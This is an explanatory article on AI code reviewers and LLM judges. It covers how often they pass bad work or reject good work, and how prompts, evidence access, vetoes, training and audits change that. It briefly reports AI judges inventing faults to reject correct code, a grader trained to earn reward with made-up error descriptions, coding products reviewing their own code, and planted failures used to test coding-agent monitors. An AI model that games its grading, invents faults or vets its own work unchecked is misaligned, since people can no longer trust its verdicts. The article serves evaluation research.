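In Chowdhury and Ferdous's data, 15.8% of all pull requests fell into the "changes requested" category, but this figure is harder to interpret. The study left out pull requests with no comments, which probably raises the figure. It also counted a pull request as approved if a reviewer requested changes and later approved the corrected version, which lowers the figure.

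Reviewers may also have become more lenient in recent years, though perhaps not because of coding agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers across 103 repositories that adopted agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study show the opposite trend, perhaps because companies that pay to monitor their engineering work also review it more carefully.

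Human reviewers can also get code fixed without formally failing it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite a study in which 45.1% of merged pull requests by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needed additional changes, far higher than any of the rates for formal requests. A reviewer can comment "this will crash on empty input", and a conscientious author will fix it. An AI reviewer's comments can work the same way, as long as someone reads and acts on them.

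An AI reviewer that requested changes on 5% of pull requests could therefore be about as strict as human reviewers in public repositories but much more lenient than reviewers at companies. The right rate also depends on the share of changes that are good.

### Why tools stick to comments

An AI reviewer that could block changes would often block good ones. Suppose 130 of every 1,000 changes need revision, in line with the companies' original 13%. If the reviewer catches 60% of those and wrongly blocks 10% of the rest, it will block 78 changes correctly and 87 wrongly, so more than half of its failing verdicts will be wrong. Unlike a mistaken comment, which a developer can ignore, a mistaken block holds up the work until someone removes it.

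Developers already ignore most AI review comments. Chowdhury and Ferdous cite an analysis in which developers acted on 60% of comments from human reviewers but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from AI reviewers, depending on the tool. When Copilot reviews a change again, it can make this worse by repeating comments that developers have already dismissed or voted down.

To measure how much of the feedback was important, Chowdhury and Ferdous calculated

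signal ratio = (comments on critical problems + comments on important problems) ÷ all comments.

Critical problems included crashes, code that wouldn't compile and security holes. Important ones included poor performance and code that would be hard to maintain. The researchers searched for keywords associated with these problems and checked the matches by hand.

They applied this measure to the 98 pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on and that were closed without merging. In 59 of them (60.2%), no more than 30% of the comments counted as signal. In 18 others (18.4%), at least 80% did. Copilot's signal ratio averaged 19.8% over 24 pull requests.

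These figures may understate how useful the comments were, because a comment that correctly reports a wrong tax calculation would count as noise if it contained none of the keywords. The figures also cover more than language models. The most common reviewer, with 36 of the 98 pull requests, was GitHub's security bot, which mainly posts alerts from a rule-based scanner.

Chowdhury and Ferdous suggest that noisy reviews contributed to developers abandoning these changes. They found that 45.2% of pull requests with only automated comments were merged, compared with 68.4% of those with only human comments. But they didn't calculate the signal ratio for merged pull requests, which may have had just as much noise. A lack of human comments could also mean nobody wanted the change.

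Noisy reviews give vendors a reason to make their tools report less. GitHub lets developers vote each Copilot comment up or down and uses the votes to improve the product. Developers can vote down a false alarm, but they can't vote on a fault Copilot missed, because there is no comment. If a vendor relied mainly on such votes, they would train its tool to avoid false alarms but not to find the faults it misses.

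AI review products limit their comments in several ways. Copilot's "Lite" setting focuses on glaring problems, while "Balanced" uses a stronger reasoning model for deeper analysis. An AI reviewer at Wealthfront, an investment company, posts nothing on most pull requests, according to Pipeline Mag. Chowdhury and Ferdous recommend using AI reviewers for narrow checks, such as security or style, and requiring a person's approval before merging. Narrow checks should produce fewer false alarms, but they leave more kinds of fault for people to find.

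### How AI scores for code compare with experts'

Letting AI reviewers fail code would help only if they rated bad code low enough to fail. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on AI judges in production, describes a test in which a judge rated 54 directories of code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness.

One directory contained a service that kept reserving memory without releasing it, so it would eventually crash under sustained use. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while the human expert gave it 1. The judge also gave an overall 4 to an interface component that kept its subscriptions running after it was removed, which wastes memory and can cause errors. The expert gave the component 2, so with a pass mark of 3, the judge would have passed both pieces of code that the experts would have failed.

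In another case, the judge gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge praised the error handling as defensive. A stricter pass mark is a poor remedy for this kind of mistake, because the judge counted a fault as a strength.

Wahi picked these cases as illustrations, but an accident in an early version of the system suggests that the judge was often too generous. While rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to the human ones, a second model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then lacked the expected scores, so the software recorded a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, because a 3 for every directory was closer to the human ratings than the judge's mix of 4s and 5s.

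In a later series of tests, the judge matched the reference score on 25 of the 54 directories. Wahi then tried stricter definitions, checking steps, and limits on the scores for memory leaks and unclosed subscriptions, but after four rounds the judge matched only 23. Making it write its reasons before its score, with the same rubric, raised the number to 28.

That is a gain of only five directories, and senior engineers supplied the reference scores for only 15 of the 54. Wahi adjusted a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, then used it to score the other 39, so the test mostly measured how well one AI agreed with another. The test also used existing code rather than proposed changes, so it doesn't show how often an AI reviewer would approve a faulty pull request.

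Other evidence points to excessive strictness. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite work by Jin and Chen, whose title refers to "systematic overcorrection", on how language models judge whether code meets its requirements. In one of Wahi's tests on contracts, an AI agent correctly identified a three-year term that broke the company's rules, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon instead. Misjudging how serious a fault is can therefore lead to false rejects as well as false accepts.

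### AI reviewing AI's code

AI reviewers also grade code that other AI systems wrote. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for signs that coding products leave, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. They identified 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents, and 248,641 of these (8.8%) had at least one AI review.

In 208,145 of those cases, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. A different product reviewed 45,269, and 4,773 had both kinds of review. Products reviewed their own code in 40 pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 and in 57,080 in the third. These counts are minimums because some AI-written changes can't be identified as AI-written.

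Copilot accounts for 80% of the same-product reviews. Some other coding agents reviewed their own pull requests much less often. Of the 2,052 Claude Code pull requests that had an AI review, for example, Claude Code reviewed only 10, and other products reviewed nearly all the rest.

If products went easy on their own code, they might comment on it less, but most of the data show the opposite.

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request, own code | Comments per pull request, other products' code |
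|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |

Most of the differences come from a minority of pull requests with many comments, which may have been larger or more complex. A reviewer can also leave many comments and still approve the change. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb don't report how often the AI reviewers approved or requested changes, so their study can't show whether products are more lenient towards their own code.

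The comments do often report suspected bugs. CodeRabbit labels its comments by type, and it marked 30% to 49% of them as potential issues, depending on which agent wrote the code. Nobody checked whether these issues were real.

Using a different product as the reviewer doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. Two products can run on the same underlying model, and one product can use several models. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb suggest planting known faults in pull requests to test whether related models miss the same faults.

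Self-review may be more common at companies than in public repositories. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The 47% is a share of respondents, not of code changes, so it can't be compared directly with the 8.8% above. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

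In the same survey, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This catches false alarms but not faults the tool didn't flag, so finding those depends on people reading the code themselves. While 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail.

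## Ways to make graders fail bad work

Letting an AI reviewer block changes would achieve little if it blocked the wrong ones, so a remedy's value depends on how much more bad work it makes the grader fail and how much more good work it makes the grader reject. The easiest remedy to try is a new prompt.

### Stricter instructions

A detailed rubric can lower a judge's scores for the same work. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 10 with two prompts. One requested only a score, while the other listed criteria and instructed the judge to reason step by step first. The detailed prompt lowered GPT-4o's average score in all 15 comparisons, by 0.21 to 0.98 points. The average scores from JudgeLM, a specialised judge, changed by at most 0.22 points and sometimes rose.

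Nobody had labelled these answers good or bad, so the lower scores may have been less accurate. The detailed prompt seems to have lowered GPT-4o's scores without making it better at telling good answers from flawed ones. When Gao and colleagues added flaws such as irrelevant references to good answers, the flawed versions scored about as far below the originals with either prompt.

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also measured both sides of the trade-off, using spreadsheets, presentations and other files that AI agents had produced for 24 investment-banking tasks. Bankers marked 2,464 rubric items as met or unmet, and about two-thirds were met. The researchers then gave their AI grader, Gandalf, extra guidance on the field's conventions and on what to inspect.

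With the guidance, Gandalf gave failing verdicts to about 54 more items. Roughly 20 of these were really unmet and 34 were met, so its true negative rate (TNR) rose by 2.4 percentage points and its true positive rate (TPR) fell by about 2.1. The guidance raised the pass mark (the criterion) but did not detectably improve overall accuracy on unmet items.

Whether a judge writes its explanation before or after the score can matter more than the wording of the rubric. A judge that gives the score first can only use the explanation to justify it. In Wahi's code-quality test, where stricter rubrics had not helped, putting the explanation first cut the average error from 0.72 to 0.57 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.67 for the original prompt.

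Wahi doesn't report whether bad code in particular got lower scores. Many newer models also reason before they write a reply, so the order within the reply probably matters less for them.

Developers can also overestimate a prompt's accuracy when they measure it on the examples they used to tune it. Wahi's judge matched 80% of the scores on the 15 directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on all 54.

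### When strict prompts produce invented faults

Asking a judge to justify its verdict can make it reject far more good work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python programs met a written requirement. Each of more than 700 tasks came with one correct and one buggy program. The simplest prompt requested only "yes" or "no". A longer one also requested a brief explanation, and the longest told the model to explain every "no" and then fix the code.

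The table gives the TPR and then the TNR on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks, in percent.

| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 / 98 | 41 / 100 | 27 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74 / 98 | 66 / 99 | 64 / 99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74 / 91 | 77 / 93 | 66 / 95 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 64 / 93 | 69 / 85 | 51 / 95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 / 83 | 13 / 93 | 16 / 94 |

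These judges were already strict with the simplest prompt, rejecting at least a quarter of the correct programs. The longest prompt made all five stricter, but there is little sign that it made them better at telling correct programs from buggy ones. Gemini's sensitivity (d′) stayed at 2.0 while its criterion (c) fell from −0.36 to −0.59.

The tradeoff was worst for GPT-4o on MBPP, a larger set of tasks. Switching from the simplest prompt to the longest reduced the number of buggy programs it accepted from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451, which would give a developer 267 more false alarms to deal with.

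In both longer prompts, the models gave the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation could not have informed the verdict. The request itself must have changed the verdicts, perhaps because asking for a fix suggests that the code needs fixing. The order could also explain why the result looks so different from Wahi's, where the judge had to write its reasons first.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs. In 48.2%, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. The model added a requirement that the task didn't contain in another 14.1%, alleged a mistake at a boundary (such as using "<" instead of "≤") in 13.2%, and misread the requirement in 11.7%. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling the model to ignore style would remove few of these false rejections.

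Jin and Chen propose using the model's own fix to check whether the fault it alleges is real. Their filter runs the original and "fixed" programs through the same tests, including extra tests based on the requirement. If the original passes them all, the alleged fault probably isn't real. This works only where someone can write good tests. The models in the study also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may invent fewer faults. Still, the results show that requiring a written fault isn't enough, and that a person or program also has to check it.

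### Giving the grader better evidence

A grader that can't see whether an agent finished its task has to guess, whatever its instructions. Dücker and colleagues designed Gandalf, a grader that works inside the agent's computing environment after the agent has finished. It chooses which files to open, runs its own checks, and can query the same tools the agent had, such as a calendar or a messaging service. It isn't permitted to change the agent's work.

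The researchers compared it with three other graders on OpenClaw, a set of personal-assistant tasks such as booking appointments and sending messages. All four used Gemini 3 Flash. About 60% of the 396 rubric items were unmet. The table gives approximate rates in percent, calculated from the reported error rates and accuracy scores.

| Grader | What it examines | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Files, tools and the final state of the environment | 95 | 94 |
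| AutoRubric | The full record of the agent's actions, but no files | 96 | 90 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, through a fixed series of steps | 82 | 79 |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from files that changed | 50 | 97 |

Archipelago failed almost all the unmet items, but also about half of the met ones. It couldn't query the tools to confirm that the agent had sent a message or made a booking, and it seems to have treated a lack of evidence as failure. Missing evidence can also make a grader too lenient. On long desktop tasks, judges given only the last five screenshots tended to accept failed runs.

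Gandalf's sensitivity (d′) on these tasks was about 3.2, compared with 1.9 for Archipelago. With a neutral pass mark, a d′ of 1.9 would give a TPR and TNR of about 83% each, and 3.2 would give about 95% each. Changing Archipelago's pass mark could not make up that difference.

Access to the environment helped much less on the banking tasks, where the text of the files contained most of the evidence. Gandalf misjudged 9.2% of the items there and Archipelago 10.3%. The two systems differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that access alone caused the gap on OpenClaw.

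The number of items a grader handles at once may also matter. On the banking tasks, Gandalf was slightly more accurate on unmet items when it graded 16 items at a time instead of 64, but this cost 2.6 times as much. Smaller batches cost even more and brought no further gain.

Sometimes a program can replace the judge. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compares a small LLM judge with a strict program on 400 answers to mathematics problems. The program extracts the final answer, translates it into algebra and accepts it only if it is equivalent to the correct one. The two disagreed on 59 answers, all accepted by the judge but not by the program. The program made no false accepts, so its false-accept rate is probably below 0.75%. It does reject some correct answers, because it rejects an answer whenever one of its steps fails.

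AI models can write programs that check work, but these programs may reject all of it. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests AI-written programs that check the work of AI agents. In one batch, about a third of the 222 programs rejected every piece of work, good or bad. Across the models tested, programs like these caused 88% to 96% of false rejects. Each has a perfect true negative rate (TNR) on its task, but testing it on one piece of work known to be good would reveal the problem.

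### Votes and vetoes

Developers can also combine the judges' verdicts differently, without changing the judges. Jain and colleagues tried a minority veto, which fails a piece of programming feedback if at least four of their 14 judges call it invalid. The veto correctly rejected 30.9% of invalid feedback (its TNR), compared with 19.2% for a majority vote. It accepted 95.5% of valid feedback (its TPR).

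In the earlier example of 4,000 pieces of feedback, 300 of them bad, the veto would catch about 93 bad pieces and the majority vote about 58. The veto would also reject about 167 good pieces, so nearly two-thirds of its failing verdicts would be wrong, a share similar to the typical single judge's.

The veto also handles missing verdicts better. In Jain and colleagues' data, 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were missing or unusable. A rule that requires a certain number of passes counts each missing verdict against the work, while a veto counts only verdicts of "invalid". But the threshold of four came from comparing different thresholds with human labels, so developers would need labelled examples to choose one for another task.

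Majority voting works when each judge is usually right, but these judges were usually wrong about bad work. If 14 judges each caught 25% of bad work and erred independently, a majority vote would catch only about 4% of it. The real vote did better because the judges tended to catch the same faults.

The same overlap in errors weakens a veto. Suppose each judge also rejects 4% of good work. If the judges' errors were independent, a four-vote veto would catch about 48% of bad work and reject only 0.2% of good work. The real veto caught 31% of bad work and rejected 4.5% of good work. The judges tended to miss the same faults and reject the same good work, so extra judges added less information than independent ones would have.

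Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes. By a common formula, if ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors, then n judges are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. For nine judges to be worth two, ρ has to be about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3 independent votes.

Disagreement among graders can still be a sign that an answer is wrong. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, most of the answers that graders disagreed on were wrong, which supports giving extra weight to a minority's objections.

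A veto can also work with repeated runs of one judge. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes accepting a proof only if all k runs accept it. Extra runs can only add reported errors, so the judge catches more bad proofs but also rejects more good ones.

Suppose a single run of the judge detects the fault in 40% of bad proofs and wrongly reports a fault in 5% of good ones. If the runs err independently, failing a proof when any of five runs reports a fault would catch 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, of the bad proofs and pass 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the good ones. The real gain would be smaller, because some faults are easy for the judge to detect and others are almost impossible, even over repeated runs.

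*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes a method that gives the judge a different view of the proof with each check. The judge checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. It stops as soon as it finds an error, so it does little work on obviously bad proofs. With n rounds, a proof that keeps passing needs up to 2ⁿ − 1 checks. In the paper's experiments, this method worked better than repeating the check or only splitting the proof. But it still rejects a proof after one reported error, so a single false alarm is enough to fail a good proof.

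### Training on failures that look like successes

Sun and colleagues tried to remove leniency by training their own judges, called OS-Shepherd, to grade computer-use runs. They trained two Qwen models, with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters, each in two stages.

In the first stage, the models learned from about 96,600 judgements, each with written reasoning. Stronger AI judges supplied the labels, and the researchers kept a run only if those judges agreed almost unanimously. About 41% of the examples were failures.

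The second stage used about 3,100 runs, mostly failures that looked like successes. The researchers picked runs on which the partly trained model's most likely verdict was wrong but some of its randomly sampled verdicts were right. The model then judged each run eight times. A correct verdict in the required format received a reward of 1, a wrong verdict in that format received 0.1, and any other output received 0.

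The table gives the TPR and then the TNR before and after both stages, in percent.

| Model | Runs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | All | 98.9 / 59.9 | 86.6 / 86.0 |
| 9 billion | Hard | 97.7 / 14.1 | 66.3 / 57.6 |
| 35 billion | All | 92.4 / 74.5 | 85.0 / 86.2 |
| 35 billion | Hard | 83.7 / 36.9 | 68.6 / 60.1 |

On the full set, the smaller model caught about 151 more failed runs but also rejected about 54 more successful ones. This is a good trade for a model that supplies training rewards, since accepting a failed run teaches an agent to repeat the failure.

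Training mainly moved the larger model's criterion, as it had the smaller model's. The larger model's d′ on the full set stayed at 2.1, while its c fell from 0.39 to about zero. On the hard runs, its d′ rose only from 0.6 to 0.7, and the smaller model's fell from 0.9 to 0.6. Sun and colleagues likewise conclude that the second stage changed where the model errs but not how often.

The training data may have limited the gain. It excluded runs on which the stronger judges disagreed, and those runs might have taught the models finer distinctions. Unanimous labels can also be wrong when the judges make the same mistakes.

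The new strictness carried over to other tests. On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, two older benchmarks where most of the runs succeeded, the 9-billion-parameter judge caught far more failures than general-purpose Qwen judges did. It judged all 1,019 runs for $1.36, compared with about $45 for GPT-5.5, which was more accurate.

### Checking the reported faults

A trained grader can learn to give the right score for an invented reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a model trained to grade mathematical proofs. The model listed any faults it found, then scored the proof 1 if it was rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, or 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. Its reward depended on how close this score was to an expert's, so it still earned the full reward if it correctly gave a bad proof a 0 but described an error that wasn't there.

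The researchers therefore trained a second model, which they call a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Experts had rated examples of the grader's analyses to provide its training data. The grader's reward became

reward = format × (1 − |grader's score − expert's score|) × quality of the analysis,

where format is 1 if the reply has the required form and 0 otherwise. The meta-verifier supplies the last term, so an invented error can now reduce the reward to zero even when the score is right.

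The average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. Analyses that explain its verdicts better are still useful for fixing the work, including when the proof-writing model that Shao and colleagues trained revises its own proofs. But the meta-verifier also produced these quality ratings, so part of the rise may show only that the grader learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

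Shao and colleagues later combined this check with a form of veto to label new proofs automatically. The grader analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier runs several checks on every analysis that reports a fault. Such an analysis counts only if most of these checks confirm it. If enough of the analyses that gave a proof its lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, it gets full marks. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

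The check can offset the main drawback of a veto. In the five-run example, if the check confirms 90% of the real faults and throws out 80% of the false alarms, each run catches 36% of bad proofs and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones. Five runs together then catch 89% of the bad proofs and pass 95% of the good ones, compared with 92% and 77% without the check. This would be a real gain in sensitivity, because the TPR rises by 18 points and the TNR falls by only 3.

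These rates are made up, and Shao and colleagues don't report a TPR or TNR for their method. They say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, and they used the method instead of human labelling in their last two rounds of training. The method relies on a reported fault being easier to check than to find, which they found to be true for proofs. This may be less true where people disagree about what counts as a fault.

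### Matching the remedy to the cause

To choose a remedy, developers can give a grader work that they know is bad and look at how it passes.

| What happens when bad work passes | Likely cause | Remedy to try | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation names a serious fault | The grader excuses faults it has found | Clearer penalties, or training on false accepts | Criterion |
| Verdicts shift when the examples in the prompt change | Lopsided examples | Balanced examples | Criterion |
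| Good and bad work get nearly the same high scores | A vague scale, or a score that hides the grader's doubts | Levels defined by rank, joint rating or score averaging | Spread of scores, sometimes their order |
| A reward model picks the best of several bad answers | Training only on comparisons | A reject-all option | Gives the scale a zero point |
| The explanation repeats the author's claims | Missing or unused evidence | Access to files and tools, or a checking program | Sensitivity |
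| Some runs find the fault and others don't | Unreliable detection | Repeated runs with a check on reported faults | Sensitivity, if the check is good |
| Every run misses the fault | The task is too hard for the grader | A stronger grader or a human expert | Sensitivity |

Clearer penalties may not work if the judge has to apply them itself, as Wahi found with score limits. The judge could instead report only whether a fault is present, and ordinary software could set the score. This would prevent the judge from naming a fatal fault and then passing the work, but work would also fail automatically if the judge invented such a fault, so the reported faults would need checking first.

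A remedy that makes a grader stricter without making it better at telling good work from bad can still be the right choice. The guidance that made Gandalf reject 34 good items to catch 20 bad ones was worthwhile if passing a bad item does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, but it made the grader worse if the two errors do equal harm.

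## Checking whether the failure rate is right

A team that has made its grader stricter still has to check whether the grader now fails the right work. No fixed quota, such as "fail at least 20%", is right for every set of work, though a quota is easy to set.

If 5% of the work is bad and the grader has to fail 20%, at least three-quarters of its failing verdicts will be wrong, even if it catches every bad piece. If 40% of the work is bad, a grader that fails exactly 20% will pass at least half of the bad pieces.

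Even a failure rate that equals the share of bad work is little evidence that a grader is accurate. The two are equal whenever the grader passes as many bad pieces as it fails good ones, however many that is. If 75 of 1,000 pieces are bad, a grader that failed 75 at random would have the right failure rate but would catch only about six of the bad ones.

Quotas make sense when places are limited, as in a competition with ten prizes, because failing there means only that other entries were better. A sudden change in the failure rate, such as a jump from 6% to 15% overnight, is also worth investigating because it means either the work or the grader has changed. To find out which, the team has to test the grader on work of known quality.

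### Running an audit

An audit needs both good and bad work, labelled by people who haven't seen the grader's verdicts. Bad work can come from past failures, such as bugs that users reported, or auditors can plant faults in good work. The auditors mix the labelled items with ordinary ones, run the grader as usual, and calculate the true negative rate (TNR) from the bad items and the true positive rate (TPR) from the good ones.

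Airport security uses a similar method. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and supervisors check how many the screeners catch.

The prompt shouldn't reveal that an item is a test, since judges can react to information about what a grade is for. The grader should also get the same evidence as in normal use. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated answers known to be right or wrong from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32 when the judges didn't see the correct answer, but 4.90 and 1.60 when they did. An audit that supplied correct answers would make a grader that normally works without them look much better than it is.

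A team that reviews only the failing verdicts will never see the bad work that passed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows a similar problem in an AI model's labels for job postings. About 95% of the postings the model flagged deserved the flag, but an estimate based on the labels was nearly 40% too low because the model had missed other postings that also deserved it.

The human labels can be wrong too. People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare, so a labeller who reads hundreds of good pieces may overlook the few bad ones. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, annotators found flaws in some of the supposedly correct answers. Removing those cases didn't change the direction of any main result, but two differences for one judge lost statistical significance.

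Some items have no single right verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that criteria can have several valid readings, and that labellers can't show this if they have to choose one rating. Auditors could let labellers mark both "pass" and "fail" as defensible, and leave items marked both ways out of the TPR and TNR.

### How many bad items an audit needs

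With m randomly chosen bad items, the 95% margin of error on the TNR is about

1.96 × √(TNR × (1 − TNR) ÷ m).

The margin of error is widest when the true negative rate (TNR) is 50%. At that rate, 96 bad items give a margin of 10 percentage points, and about 384 give a margin of 5.

Finding 96 bad items means labelling about 1,280 random items if 7.5% of the work is bad, or 9,600 if only 1% is. Collecting known failures requires less labelling, but their source can distort the result. Using bad work that the grader caught will make its TNR look too high, while using bad work that it let through to users will make it look too low.

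A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence. A grader that fails all 20 of 20 bad items could still pass up to about 14% of such work. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of demographic bias in AI decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage, reports the smallest effect that each of its tests could reliably detect. An audit that finds no problem with a grader should also report the smallest effect it could reliably detect.

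### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Planted faults can be easier to spot than real ones. Someone asked to spoil a good answer may add one obvious mistake, while a real mistake often fits the rest of the work because the same misunderstanding shaped all of it. But planted faults can also be harder to spot, because auditors usually add only one per item, which gives the grader fewer chances to notice a problem.

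Planting faults in real records can make a test more realistic. For *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research inserted failures such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions into AI coding sessions. It then had 16 models score how severe the problems were from 1 to 10, using 2,904 records in total. Some models were systematically harsher than others.

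Auditors should also read a sample of the items they have planted. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test in Turkish and English that used AI-written false answers. A length setting had cut one model's false answers to a few words, and these truncated answers produced a 32-point difference between the languages. The difference was statistically robust, so the usual significance tests did not reveal the problem.

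Auditors can check whether planted faults are realistic by comparing how often the grader fails items with planted faults and items with real ones. Suppose it fails 40 of 50 items with planted faults and 20 of 50 with real faults. The gap is 40 points, with a margin of error of about 17, so the planted faults are clearly too easy. Auditors could still use them to check whether the grader has changed since the last audit, but they would overestimate its true negative rate (TNR).

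### Repeating the audit

An audit can go out of date even if the team changes nothing. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested models from five providers three times over 13 months, having them decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A model called by the same name a year later showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of changes and retirements. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response and repeating the audit whenever the model changes. Regular checks are useful too, since a provider may not announce a change.

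These checks can be small if the old and new graders score the same items, because differences between the items then cancel out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends about 24 items chosen to cover the range of quality, and a larger check if the result is borderline. For one pair of versions, disagreement was 12.5%, close to the audit's 10% limit, and small samples agreed on the verdict only about 70% of the time.

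Such a check can't replace a full audit, because if 12 of the 24 items are bad, the margin of error on the TNR can reach 28 points. Counting criticisms isn't a good substitute for counting verdicts either. In an exploratory analysis in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a newer Qwen judge cited 0.77 more defects per item than its predecessor, yet its overall assessments were more positive.

### Correcting the pass rate

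Once a team knows a grader's TPR and TNR, it can estimate how much of the work is good from the observed pass rate, p. Solving the earlier pass-rate equation for g, the share of good work, gives

g = (p + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. For the lenient judge of programming feedback, p is 94.4%, TPR is 96% and TNR is 25%, so g = 0.194 ÷ 0.21, or about 92.4%. The true figure was 92.5%, and the difference comes from rounding.

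Dividing by 0.21 also magnifies any error in p, so each percentage point of error moves the answer by nearly five points. Errors in the TPR and TNR also change the answer. In the table, p stays at 94.4% and only one of the two rates changes at a time.

| TPR | TNR | Estimated share of good work |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 25% | 92.4% |
| 97% | 25% | 88.2% |
| 95% | 25% | 97.0% |
| 94% | 25% | 102.1% (impossible) |
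| 96% | 15% | 85.5% |
| 96% | 35% | 94.8% |

A one-point error in the TPR changes the estimate by more than four points because nearly all the work is good. An audit that measures the TNR on hundreds of bad items but the TPR on only twenty good ones is therefore a poor basis for this correction.

The raw pass rate isn't always too high, even for a lenient judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that it is too low when g is above

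(1 − TNR) ÷ (2 − TPR − TNR).

If more than 94.9% of the work is good, the programming judge rejects more good pieces than it accepts bad ones.

Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in all three rates. If n is the number of unlabelled items, and people have labelled m₀ bad items and m₁ good ones, then approximately

variance of g = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − g)²·TNR(1 − TNR) ÷ m₀ + g²·TPR(1 − TPR) ÷ m₁] ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)².

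The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for limited samples.

Suppose the programming judge grades 4,000 unlabelled pieces, and people label another 1,280 random pieces, of which 96 are bad and 1,184 are good. The corrected estimate of the share of good pieces is 92.5%, plus or minus 6.7 points. The human labels alone give the same estimate with a margin of only 1.4 points. With a judge this weak, the team would do better to report the human result alone.

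A method called prediction-powered inference avoids this problem by starting from the human labels:

g = share of labelled items that are good + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled items − judge's pass rate on labelled items).

The number λ reflects how much the judge's verdicts help, and is small for a weak judge. If people mark 92.5% of the labelled items as good, λ is 0.3, and the judge's pass rate is one point lower on the unlabelled items than on the labelled ones, the estimate falls to 92.2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found in simulations that a refined version of this method gave reliable confidence intervals even when the judge was weak.

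### Using the same error rates for another model

A team can save more labelling by measuring the grader's TPR and TNR once and reusing them in the correction formula for other models' answers. This works only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on those answers.

Fiedler tested this with two judges and exam answers from two small models. The table gives J (TPR + TNR − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

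| Judge | Subject | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large | Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |

Using the same error rates for both models was reasonable for Gemma 4 in mathematics, but in biology it led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In one of Fiedler's simulated cases, J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and the shared correction made the comparison less accurate than no correction.

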